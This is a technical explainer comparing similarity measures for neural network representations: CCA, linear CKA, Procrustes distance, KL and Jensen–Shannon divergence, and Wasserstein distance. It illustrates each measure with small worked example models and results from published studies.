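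| Measure | Correct matches, convolutional networks | Correct matches, Transformers (lowest to highest of four points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
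| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) was far ahead on convolutional networks, but the results on Transformers were much less one-sided, and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points. This may be because all the Transformer layers have the same width, so differences in width could not bias the choice of layer. The number of inputs, 75,804 words and word pieces, may also have mattered, because CCA is sensitive to it.

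Linear CKA did better at the remaining point, just after the network rescales each unit separately. There it showed attention and feed-forward sublayers alternating in a checkerboard pattern that was consistent across networks. CCA can't detect this pattern because it gives the same scores before and after the rescaling.

The test assumes that corresponding layers have the same role, which is plausible for copies of one architecture. Passing it shows only that a measure can tell layers apart. It doesn't show that the difference between scores of 0.7 and 0.8 is meaningful.

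### Linear CKA

Linear CKA starts from the n-by-n matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between inputs. It treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For a centred X with left singular vectors uᵢ and singular values sᵢ,

XXᵀ = s₁²u₁u₁ᵀ + s₂²u₂u₂ᵀ + …

Write the left singular vectors of Y as wⱼ and its singular values as tⱼ. Multiplying matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and adding them up gives the sum of sᵢ²tⱼ²(uᵢᵀwⱼ)² over all pairs i and j. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists gives

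CKA = Σᵢⱼ sᵢ²tⱼ²(uᵢᵀwⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ sᵢ⁴) √(Σⱼ tⱼ⁴)).

Mean squared canonical correlation and CKA both sum the squared overlaps (uᵢᵀwⱼ)². Mean squared canonical correlation weights them all equally, while CKA weights each one in proportion to the product of the variances of its two patterns, uᵢ in one model and wⱼ in the other.

For A and B, the numerator is 16 × 16 + 4 × 4 = 272 and the denominator is also 272, so CKA is 1. For A and C, the second patterns don't overlap, so the numerator drops to 256 and CKA is 256/272, or about 0.94.

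The same numerator equals the sum of squared entries of YᵀX, so computing CKA requires no matrix decomposition. Statisticians already knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient, and before that as Tucker's congruence coefficient.

The weights also deal with the problem of too many units. Low-variance directions can fill up the space without changing the score much, so adding the two tiny third units to A and C leaves their CKA at 0.94. CKA is not invariant to every invertible map, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

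Kornblith and colleagues also describe measures between CCA and CKA, based on canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA. These measures replace the weight s² with s²/(s² + κ). All patterns count equally when κ = 0, as in CCA, and the score approaches CKA as κ grows. For A and C, with the same κ for both models, the score rises from 0.5 at κ = 0 to 0.72 at κ = 4, and approaches 0.94 as κ grows further. Kornblith and colleagues advise against using these measures for exploration because there is no obvious way to choose κ.

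In one experiment they checked CKA against an independent measurement, the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer. They made a convolutional network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, which reduced its accuracy. Measured by CKA, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. This matched the classifiers' accuracy, which stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

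### What the weighting costs

CKA can be high even when two models differ in something important, if that difference has low variance. A and C score 0.94, which makes them look almost the same, but no weighted sum of C's units can reproduce A's second unit. In A, the second pattern has a quarter of the variance of the first, but its overlap gets only a sixteenth of the weight because CKA multiplies the variances from both models.

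In large models, a few directions can determine almost the whole CKA score. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the CKA between neighbouring layers of LLaMA-2 chat models. The canonical correlations between the layers' top three principal components followed the same pattern, including sharp drops at layers 4 and 12, but those between the top ten did not.

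CKA can also be low for models that contain the same information. A* is the earlier copy of model A with its second unit's activations multiplied by 4. The table compares the full planes of A and A*, and of both earlier pairs.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic distance | 0 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Chordal distance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
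| Projection-weighted CCA (weights from A) | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

A is much closer to C than to a rescaled copy of itself when measured by CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves the stronger result that two representations can support exactly the same function while their linear CKA is arbitrarily close to zero. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) therefore treats linear CKA as a description of overall geometry and warns against using it in place of testing whether two models can perform the same tasks.

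CKA's advantage over CCA depends on the singular values being unequal. If the layers have equal width and all the patterns in each model have the same variance, the weights cancel and CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation. Min and Wang (2025) show in *DOCS* that CCA, SVCCA without truncation and linear CKA all give a constant score to any two square orthogonal matrices of the same size. They were comparing the weights of language models, which can be close to orthogonal. Whitening, a preprocessing step that gives every direction equal variance, causes the same problem for activations. If there are also enough units to fill the space of patterns, linear CKA is 1 for every pair of models.

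## Why does Euclidean distance between activations mislead?

The simplest way to compare two representations is to subtract one matrix from the other and measure the size of the difference. The Frobenius distance, written ‖X − Y‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X − Y. This is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two matrices treated as long lists of numbers. Unlike canonical correlations and linear CKA, which ignore rotation by construction, the Frobenius distance can change when one representation is rotated.

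The Frobenius distance is defined only if both layers have the same number of units, and it matches those units by position. Williams and colleagues point out that reordering a network's units therefore produces a nonzero distance between the original network and the reordered one.

For input 1, model A's (2, 1) and model B's (−1, 2) differ by (3, −1), which has a squared length of 10. The other three inputs each contribute 10 as well, so the distance from A to B is √40 ≈ 6.32. A and C agree on inputs 1 and 2 and differ by 2 in the second unit on inputs 3 and 4, so their distance is √8 ≈ 2.83. B is just A rotated by 90°, while C lacks one of A's two patterns, yet C is less than half as far from A as B is.

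The error depends on the angle of rotation. A copy of A rotated by an angle φ is √(40(1 − cos φ)) away from A. A rotation of 37° puts the copy as far from A as C is, and a rotation of 180° puts it 8.94 away, the largest distance possible between two matrices of this length. In a layer with hundreds of units, a random rotation almost always moves X by about √2 times its length, which is about the distance between two unrelated matrices of that length.

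### Why the rest of the network doesn't notice

The hidden state that passes between a transformer's blocks is called the residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows algebraically how a rotated copy of a model, such as the rotated Llama 2, can keep the same outputs. Suppose a block computes W₂σ(W₁x), where x is the stream as a column of numbers and σ is the nonlinearity. The rotated copy replaces x with Qx and W₁ with W₁Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity, W₁QᵀQx = W₁x, so σ receives the same input as before. Replacing W₂ with QW₂ then rotates the block's output to match the stream.

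Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so every layer must use the same rotation Q, as must the first and last weight matrices (*ARO*, 2026). In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a trained language model. The rotations changed its test loss, about 3.02, by much less than training with a different random seed does.

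### Rotating before measuring

Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotating Y doesn't change its length, so only the last term depends on Q, and the best Q makes the trace as large as possible.

Let YᵀX = UΣVᵀ be a singular value decomposition, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. These U and V belong to the product YᵀX, not to X. The trace of a product stays the same when its first factor moves to the end, so

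tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(VΣUᵀQ) = tr(ΣUᵀQV) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …,

where Z = UᵀQV. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity, which means Q = UVᵀ. The trace then equals σ₁ + σ₂ + …, known as the nuclear norm and written ‖YᵀX‖\*. The result is

Procrustes distance² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖\*.

The order of the factors is worth checking when coding this. The *Supplementary Information* to Williams and colleagues' paper starts from XᵀY instead, and its lemma states Q = UVᵀ, but the proof of that lemma gives VUᵀ.

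In the example, BᵀA has rows (0, −4) and (16, 0), so its singular values are 16 and 4, and the squared distance from A to B is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. CᵀA has 16 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the squared distance from A to C is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16 = 8, and the distance stays at 2.83. No rotation reduces it, and flipping the sign of C's second unit only moves the mismatch from inputs 3 and 4 to inputs 1 and 2.

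Linear CKA uses the same matrix YᵀX but adds up its squared singular values, so it gives less weight to weak patterns. Dividing the nuclear norm by ‖X‖‖Y‖ gives a Procrustes version of the score, which is the cosine of an angle. For A and C the cosine is 16/20 = 0.8, compared with a CKA of 0.94. Uniform scaling also leaves the angle unchanged, whereas doubling all of A's activations gives a copy at a distance of 4.47 from A.

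### Shape metrics for many networks

Statisticians define the shape of a set of landmarks as what remains after removing position, size and rotation. Williams and colleagues extend this idea to a family of distances called generalised shape metrics. The researcher prepares the activation matrices, for example by centring or scaling them, then chooses a set of allowed transformations. The metric is the smallest distance or angle between them that any allowed transformation can achieve.

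Procrustes distance is the smallest Euclidean distance between two centred activation matrices when one can be rotated or reflected freely. If only reorderings are allowed, the comparison matches single units instead. Whitening the matrices before rotating them gives the angle whose cosine is the mean canonical correlation, and partial whitening gives measures between these two extremes. For convolutional layers, a stricter version allows rotations across filters but not across image positions.

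The table includes A\*, the copy of A with its second unit multiplied by 4.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and A\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance | 6.32 | 2.83 | 6 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 2.83 | 6 |
| Procrustes angle | 0° | 37° | 37° |
| Angle after full whitening | 0° | 60° | 0° |

By the Procrustes angle, C and the rescaled copy are equally far from A, whereas CKA put C much closer.

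These measures satisfy the triangle inequality because alignments can be chained. If one rotation best fits Y to Z and another best fits Z to X, applying both in that order brings Y within d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y) of X. The best direct rotation brings Y at least as close. This argument requires that combining two allowed transformations gives another allowed transformation, and that applying the same transformation to two matrices preserves the distance between them. Arbitrary linear maps fail the second condition because they can shrink distances.

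Clustering algorithms often rely on this inequality, and Williams and colleagues checked how often it fails when researchers use one minus the cosine instead of the angle. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. Among image classifiers from a public collection, compared at their first layer, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs were. Violations are more likely when many networks are nearly alike, because the two measures grow most differently at small angles. For the brain regions, the clustering trees built from the two measures were only about 85% similar.

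A distance can meet every condition for a metric without showing which representations are more similar. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, give the example of a distance that is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others, so all non-equivalent pairs are equally far apart. They also require that the distance between two representations equal the length of a path between them, which lets them treat a network's layers as steps on a path from input to output.

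### Padding the narrower layer

Padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros adds dimensions for the rotation without changing any distance or angle between inputs.

Suppose model D has one unit with activations 2, 2, −2 and −2, the same as A's first unit. After padding, its points are (2, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (−2, 0), and its Procrustes distance from A is 2, the length of A's second column, which D lacks. D is also 2 away from C, so the route from A to C through D has length 4, more than the direct distance of 2.83. The subspace distance that ignored missing dimensions gave 0 for both steps and broke the triangle inequality.

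Lange and colleagues pad layers with fewer than 100 units and reduce wider ones to their top 100 principal components, which discards some variance. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) pads every model's representations to the width of the widest. It then alternates between rotating each model's representations to fit a common average and recomputing that average. This puts many models in one coordinate system.

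### Rotations between trained language models

Models A and B are exact rotations of each other by design. A rotation can also account for much of the difference between separately trained networks. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two models nearly agree on the inner products between their representations of the inputs, some orthogonal map brings the two sets of representations close together.

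Zhou, Salhan and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), using language models each trained on one language. They used translated sentences to fit a map from one model's final layer to the other's, then checked whether the point nearest to each new mapped sentence was its translation.

| Map | Mean squared error | Translations found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.258 | 0.2% |
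| One rotation | 0.689 | 88.7% |
| Any affine map | 0.439 | 81.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.456 | 80.9% |

Without a map, the raw coordinates were useless for finding translations, although linear CKA between the same layers was 0.713. The affine map reduced the squared error further than the rotation did but found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens because the affine map stretches some directions more than others, which distorts the angles that the search relies on.

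They also checked that the rotation carries usable information. While a German model completed a sentence about one country's capital, they replaced its activations for that country with an English model's activations for another. With the rotation, this made the second country's capital more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement activations came from the German model. Without the rotation, the English model's activations did worse than random ones.

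These models shared one architecture. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares models with different architectures after reducing each model's activations to 100 dimensions. At the final layer, using one rotation per model gave retrieval accuracies of 0.91 and 0.93 on two sets of inputs, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 when using a separate linear map for each pair of models. The rotations were worthwhile only at that layer.

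### Features that failed to transfer

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to split them into interpretable parts. Its encoder turns the activations into a long list of features, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each active feature. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied autoencoders trained on one network to others that differed in their random seed. McCann used a two-layer transformer that checks brackets and nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters.

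McCann scored each reconstruction by the share of variance it explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. On the bracket task, the score was negative at every internal point of the other networks. On Pythia, average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and were negative from the third block onward. McCann then fitted one Procrustes rotation per pair of networks at each point, using a single batch of activations, and left the autoencoder unchanged. Scores rose to 0.976–0.990 on the bracket task and 0.85–0.99 on Pythia.

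The recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears from these numbers. On the bracket task, random Gaussian points with the right mean and covariance scored between 0.94 and 0.98. McCann cites this to show how badly the unrotated transfer failed, but it also means that a high score requires little more than matching these two statistics. A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same inputs in both networks. On Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two networks rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, well short of full agreement.

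McCann also concludes that the rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones, which is hard to reconcile with another result. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on different Pythia runs had an average best-match cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. Among 4,096 random directions in Pythia's 512 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine of about 0.2. The high figure is more surprising because *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that autoencoders often learn different features even when they are trained on the same model and only their seeds differ. One guess is that McCann's autoencoders all started from the same weights and many features barely moved.

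McCann, an independent researcher, also presented the work in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, and asked readers to scrutinise the claim of uniform randomness in particular. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour) before using them on another model, but presents the benefit as a prediction rather than a result. The experiments don't show whether the recovery holds in models with billions of parameters.

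### When a rotation is not harmless

A rotation is harmless only if linear weights can undo it before any operation acts on the coordinates separately. Suppose a ReLU acts directly on model A's activations. Its outputs for the four inputs are (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are all different. If we first rotate A's activations 45° anticlockwise, both coordinates of inputs 3 and 4 are negative, so the ReLU sends both inputs to (0, 0) and no later layer can separate them. The Procrustes distance between A and the rotated copy is still 0.

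Activations taken just after a ReLU also have meaningful axes. They can't be negative, and most rotations would make some of them negative, so no choice of weights could produce those rotated versions.

Normalisation can also single out axes. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a test that rotated random data, normalised it, rotated it back and compared the result with normalising alone. The largest difference was about two millionths (rounding error) with RMSNorm, but 0.92 with LayerNorm, 1.3 with batch normalisation and 2.1 with group normalisation. *SliceGPT* (2024) works around this for LayerNorm by moving the subtraction of the mean into the neighbouring weights, which leaves an RMSNorm.

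Training can favour particular axes even when the trained network would work equally well with any others. Elhage and colleagues found far more extreme values along the residual stream's standard axes than along randomly rotated ones. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, which adjusts each weight's step size separately. A follow-up forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappeared in a small model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

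Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, but with the internal coordinates of the attention heads rotated in one of them. The two kept computing the same function when trained with gradient descent, but diverged at the first step with Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine what each head attends to differed by 56% of their size.

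Procrustes distance ignores the axes and therefore misses a little of what language models have in common. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each unit in one language model's residual stream with its most correlated unit in another's. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one of the models. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. It also grew during training in Pythia models of five sizes, including the one McCann used, so the rotation between two runs is probably not quite uniformly random. The best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than the original axes, so most of the agreement between models doesn't lie along single units. De Varda and colleagues note that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision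 networks. Procrustes distance therefore ignores more of what those networks have in common.

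## When does KL divergence fail on activations?

Frobenius and Procrustes distances compare activations input by input. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares two whole clouds of activations and ignores which input produced which point. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q,

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

KL(P‖Q) is the average log ratio of P's density to Q's at points drawn from P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is zero only when the two distributions are the same, but it is not a metric, because swapping P and Q usually changes the value.

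If P puts probability in a region where Q has none, the ratio divides by zero and KL is infinite. Regions where Q has probability but P has none add nothing to the average. For example, KL from a uniform distribution on [0, 1] to one on [0, 2] is log 2, about 0.69, but KL in the other direction is infinite. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of two distributions that each put all their probability on a single point. KL between them is infinite whether the points are 0.001 apart or 1,000 apart.

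A finite set of activations, treated as a distribution, puts all its probability on individual points. Models A and B have no points in common, so the KL divergence between their raw activations is infinite. Models A and C have the same four points, so the KL divergence between them is 0, even though they assign those points to different inputs.

### Why activations rarely share a support

Collecting more activations doesn't solve the problem if the underlying distributions occupy different regions. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove that a network built from linear maps and common nonlinearities, such as ReLU, can't add dimensions to its input. They studied networks that generate images, but their argument also applies to hidden layers. If a layer of 1,000 units takes its input from a layer of 100, its activations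 lie on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions, which take up no volume in the 1,000-dimensional space.

They then prove that KL is infinite in both directions for two distributions on such surfaces, however close together, unless the surfaces align perfectly. Shifting each surface by a tiny random amount destroys perfect alignment with probability 1, so it doesn't happen by accident. For example, two different planes through the origin share at most a line, and a distribution spread over a plane puts zero probability on any line, so KL is infinite in both directions.

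Large language models come close to this situation. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that, in six models with residual streams about 5,000 units wide, 30 principal components carried 40–90% of the variability. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components could hold 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, where a few activations are enormous, while other models needed hundreds of components at every depth.

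According to *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020), however, natural data probably lie close to a low-dimensional surface but almost never exactly on it. The remaining directions may also matter. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that language models with up to 7 billion parameters need 70–90% of their width to keep their behaviour within 5% of normal. KL may therefore be finite in principle for real activations, but its value can depend heavily on directions with very little variance.

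### Fitting Gaussians

Computing KL from samples requires an estimate of both densities. *Wasserstein Distance Rivals Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Knowledge Distillation* (2024) rules out histograms and similar methods for hidden layers, because these have too many dimensions and too few samples. A histogram with ten bins per unit would already have 10²⁰ cells for a layer of 20 units. The usual substitute is to fit a Gaussian to each cloud. For two Gaussians with equal means and covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q in d dimensions,

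KL(P‖Q) = ½ [tr(Σ_Q⁻¹Σ_P) − d + log(det Σ_Q / det Σ_P)].

*KD²M* (2025) gives this formula too, but its shortened version for diagonal covariances leaves out the factor of ½, which doubles the result.

Dividing XᵀX by n gives covariances of diag(4, 1) for A and C, diag(1, 4) for B, and diag(4, 16) for A\*, the copy of A with its second unit multiplied by 4. (Dividing by n − 1 would rescale all of them equally and leave KL unchanged.)

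| Other model | KL from A to it | KL from it to A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A\* | 0.92 | 6.11 |

KL therefore ranks C above B because it penalises B for a rotation that the next layer could undo and can't detect that C swaps two inputs. The values for A\* also show that KL is asymmetric. KL from A\* to A is large because A\* often produces activations that would be very rare in A, but A's activations are not especially rare in A\*.

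The formula also requires Σ_Q to be invertible. The covariance of n centred points has rank at most n − 1, so a layer of 4,096 units needs at least 4,097 inputs for its fitted Gaussian to have a density.

KL also can't directly compare layers of different widths, because no ratio of densities exists between a distribution on a line and one on a plane. Padding the narrower layer with zeros works for Procrustes distance but makes KL infinite, since the padded distribution has no spread in the added dimensions. *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions* (Cai and Lim, 2020) instead projects the higher-dimensional distribution down in every direction, allows any shift, and takes the smallest KL. This version also ignores rotations when the widths are equal, so it correctly gives 0 for A and B. But it can reach 0 too easily. A one-unit layer with Gaussian activations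 of any variance between 1 and 4 has distance 0 to A's Gaussian, because some direction in A has that variance.

### One direction at an angle

Suppose two models have two units each, and we keep only one direction from each model, with variance 4. Let t be the angle between the two directions. Each Gaussian then lies on a line. At t = 0 the lines coincide and KL is 0. At any other angle up to 90° the lines meet only at the origin, so KL is infinite whether t is 0.001° or 90°.

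A common fix is to add a small variance e in every direction, known as a noise floor. If u and v are vectors of length 1 along the two lines, the covariances become 4uuᵀ + eI and 4vvᵀ + eI, where I is the identity matrix. They have equal determinants, so the logarithm in the Gaussian formula vanishes, and the rest simplifies to

KL = 8 sin²t / (e(4 + e)).

| Angle | e = 0.01 | e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
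| 1° | 0.06 | 6.1 |
| 10° | 6.0 | 603 |
| 90° | 200 | 20,000 |

At a fixed angle, making the floor a hundred times smaller makes KL about a hundred times larger. A KL of about 6 could come from a 10° difference with the larger floor or a 1° difference with the smaller one. At 10°, the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians is about 0.35 with either floor.

KL depends on the floor because it compares variances by their ratio. When two Gaussians have the same axes, an axis whose variance is r times as large in P as in Q adds ½(r − 1 − log r) to KL(P‖Q). A ratio of 100 adds about 47 nats whether the variances are 100 and 1 or 0.0001 and 0.000001. Linear CKA, by contrast, gives almost no weight to directions with little variance. KL's sensitivity to these directions isn't necessarily a fault if they affect the model's behaviour, but it makes the result depend on the variances that are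 hardest to estimate and that a floor changes most.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and smoothing

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

M has probability wherever P or Q does, so neither term can be infinite. JS is also symmetric, and its square root is a metric. But if P and Q don't overlap, M has half of P's density wherever P has probability, so the log ratio there is log 2. The same holds for Q, so JS is log 2 (about 0.69) however far apart P and Q are.

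In the one-direction example without a noise floor, JS is 0 at 0° and log 2 at every other angle up to 90°. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a mismatch with the geometry rather than a mathematical defect. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that the gradient of JS is zero when the supports don't overlap, so JS can't be used to train one such distribution to match the other.

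Smoothing restores the overlap but adds a parameter, the amount of noise. Arjovsky and Bottou note that adding noise to both distributions makes JS small when their surfaces are close, but they reject this noisy JS as a measure of the original distributions because it depends on the amount of noise. Adding noise to only one distribution doesn't help. If P lies on a low-dimensional surface and Q is P plus Gaussian noise in every direction, JS is log 2 even when the noise is imperceptible.

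The same trade-off appears with discrete probabilities. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), which trained a network to predict the behaviour of artificial agents, found KL unstable when one distribution gave some outcome very little probability. It used JS because adding a small uniform probability to every outcome would have required an arbitrary choice of how much to add. JS worked because the distributions covered the same outcomes and generally overlapped, whereas activations from two networks may not overlap at all.

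### Comparing predictions on the same inputs

Schütt (2024), in *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations*, compares the predictions that simple linear readouts would make from each model on the same n inputs, instead of comparing activation spaces directly. A readout is a weighted sum of the units. If its weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, its n outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance proportional to XXᵀ. This matrix is n × n regardless of the layer's width, so the predictions of any two models lie in the same n-dimensional space.

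XXᵀ is still singular when there are more inputs than units, so Schütt adds noise to the predictions. He rescales XXᵀ to an average variance of 1 per input and mixes it with the identity matrix:

Σ = (1 − a) n XXᵀ / tr(XXᵀ) + a I,

where a is the share of noise. He then compares the two Gaussians by the square root of JS (with base-2 logarithms, so that it runs from 0 to 1) or by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Total variation measures how reliably an observer could guess, from one random readout, which model produced it. Neither distance has a general closed form here, so Schütt estimates them from 10,000 random draws per model.

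Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation leaves the rescaled matrix unchanged. But the method doesn't centre the activations, so adding a constant offset to each unit can change the distance.

The noise share a has to grow with the number of inputs n, because otherwise nearly all models become perfectly distinguishable and every distance approaches 1. Schütt sets a = bn/(1 + bn) with b = 1/100, which gives a = 0.5 for 100 inputs and about 0.04 for four.

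For the small models, symmetry makes it possible to calculate the total variation distance exactly:

| Noise share a | A and B | A and C | A and A\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Unlike KL between the activation clouds, this method gives the right answer for both B and C because it is a paired comparison. But the noise share still affects the result and can change the ranking. The rescaled copy A\* is closer to A than C is when there is little noise, but C is closer when there is more, because the noise hides the low-variance pattern on which A and C differ.

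Schütt tested the method on image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On 200 photographs, AlexNet and ResNet-18 had similar representations in their convolutional layers but diverged towards the output. The layers of a Vision Transformer fell into three groups with abrupt jumps between them, although all its blocks have the same architecture.

The two distances were almost interchangeable across all pairs of layers in AlexNet and ResNet-50 (correlation 0.9998). They broadly agreed with linear CKA but tended to place layers further apart. With 100 images per comparison, the median standard deviation across random image samples was 0.009 for total variation and 0.016 for CKA. With 25 images, total variation and CKA were about equally variable. Schütt cautions that these figures depend on the average distance, which differs between measures. The method uses n-by-n matrices for n inputs, which limits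 it to a few thousand inputs.

### When KL is the right choice

KL is a good choice when both distributions use the same coordinates and overlap, and there is enough data to estimate them. For example, it can compare a single layer's activations on two sets of inputs to check whether new data produce unusual activations. The asymmetry is useful here because KL(new ‖ old) is large when the new data often produce activations that were rare in the old data.

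KL is also invariant to any invertible change of coordinates applied to both distributions, unlike Euclidean distance. The change multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in their ratio. If we multiply the second unit by 4 in both A and B, KL between their Gaussians stays at 1.125, while the Frobenius distance rises from 6.32 to 18.4. A researcher comparing two datasets within one layer can therefore use KL without worrying about the arbitrary scale of each unit. This invariance doesn't help when comparing separately trained networks, because each network has its own coordinates.

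When there are too few inputs to fit a full covariance, we can project both clouds onto the same few directions before computing KL. Cai and Lim prove that projecting both distributions orthogonally onto the same subspace never increases KL, so the projected value is a lower bound on the original. For the Gaussians fitted to A and B, KL is 0.81 using only the first unit and 1.125 using both. The bound isn't guaranteed if we project each cloud onto its own leading directions, and KL is again infinite if those directions differ.

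## What does Wasserstein distance measure, and how is it computed?

Wasserstein distance treats each probability distribution as a pile of sand with a total mass of 1 and measures how far the mass must travel to turn one pile into the other. Gaspard Monge studied this kind of problem in 1781, when he asked how to move a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort. Wasserstein distance depends on distances between points instead of ratios of densities, so it stays finite for two clouds of activations with no points in common, where KL divergence is infinite.

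Suppose one cloud has points xᵢ with masses aᵢ and the other has points yⱼ with masses bⱼ. A coupling is a table P whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. No entry can be negative, row i must add up to aᵢ, and column j must add up to bⱼ. The Wasserstein distance W2 comes from the cheapest coupling:

W2² = the smallest possible value of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

Monge required all the mass at a point to go to the same destination. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich allowed it to split. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) explains that under Monge's rule two points can merge into one but not the reverse, so the transport cost isn't symmetric and can be infinite.

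### Two problems by hand

Suppose one distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and another has a third of its mass at each of 0, 2 and 4. The cheapest coupling moves a sixth of the mass from each end to the middle and leaves the rest in place:

| | to 0 | to 2 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| from 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each sixth of the mass moves a distance of 2, so W2² = 4/6 + 4/6 = 4/3 and W2 ≈ 1.15. Putting 1/6 in every cell is also a valid coupling, but its mean squared distance is 6.67. The optimal table has four nonzero entries. Peyré notes that between distributions on n and m points, some optimal coupling has at most n + m − 1 nonzero entries.

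If both clouds have the same number of points, all with equal mass, some optimal coupling matches the points one to one. Each of model A's points has one model B point at a squared distance of 2, and the other three are at 10, 10 and 18. No two of A's points share the same nearest point in B, so the optimal matching pairs each point with its nearest one. W2² is therefore 2, and W2 is √2 ≈ 1.41.

This matching pairs A's point for input 1, (2, 1), with B's point for input 2, (1, 2). None of the four matches joins points from the same input. Matching by input is also a valid coupling, so W2 cannot exceed the Frobenius distance divided by √n, which is 3.16 for A and B.

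W2 is a metric because it is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality holds because couplings can be chained. If the first coupling moves some mass to a point and the second spreads that point's mass over several destinations, we can send the moved mass on to those destinations in the same proportions. This gives a valid coupling from the first distribution to the third, and the best such coupling moves mass no farther in root-mean-square distance.

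### Exact computation and its cost

Trying every matching soon becomes impossible as the number of points grows. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) point out in *Computational Optimal Transport* that two sets of 70 points have more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible matchings. Linear programming can find the best coupling without trying them all, because the quantity being minimized and the constraints are both linear in P. Standard solvers take a number of steps proportional to n³ log n for n inputs, so doubling the number of inputs makes the computation take a little more than eight times as long. For 10,000 inputs, the table of distances has 100 million entries.

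In one dimension, sorting both sets of values gives the best matching. If x < x′ and y < y′, matching x with y′ and x′ with y makes the total squared distance 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y) larger than matching them in order. The best matching therefore pairs the smallest value in one set with the smallest in the other, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. Sorting n values takes about n log n steps.

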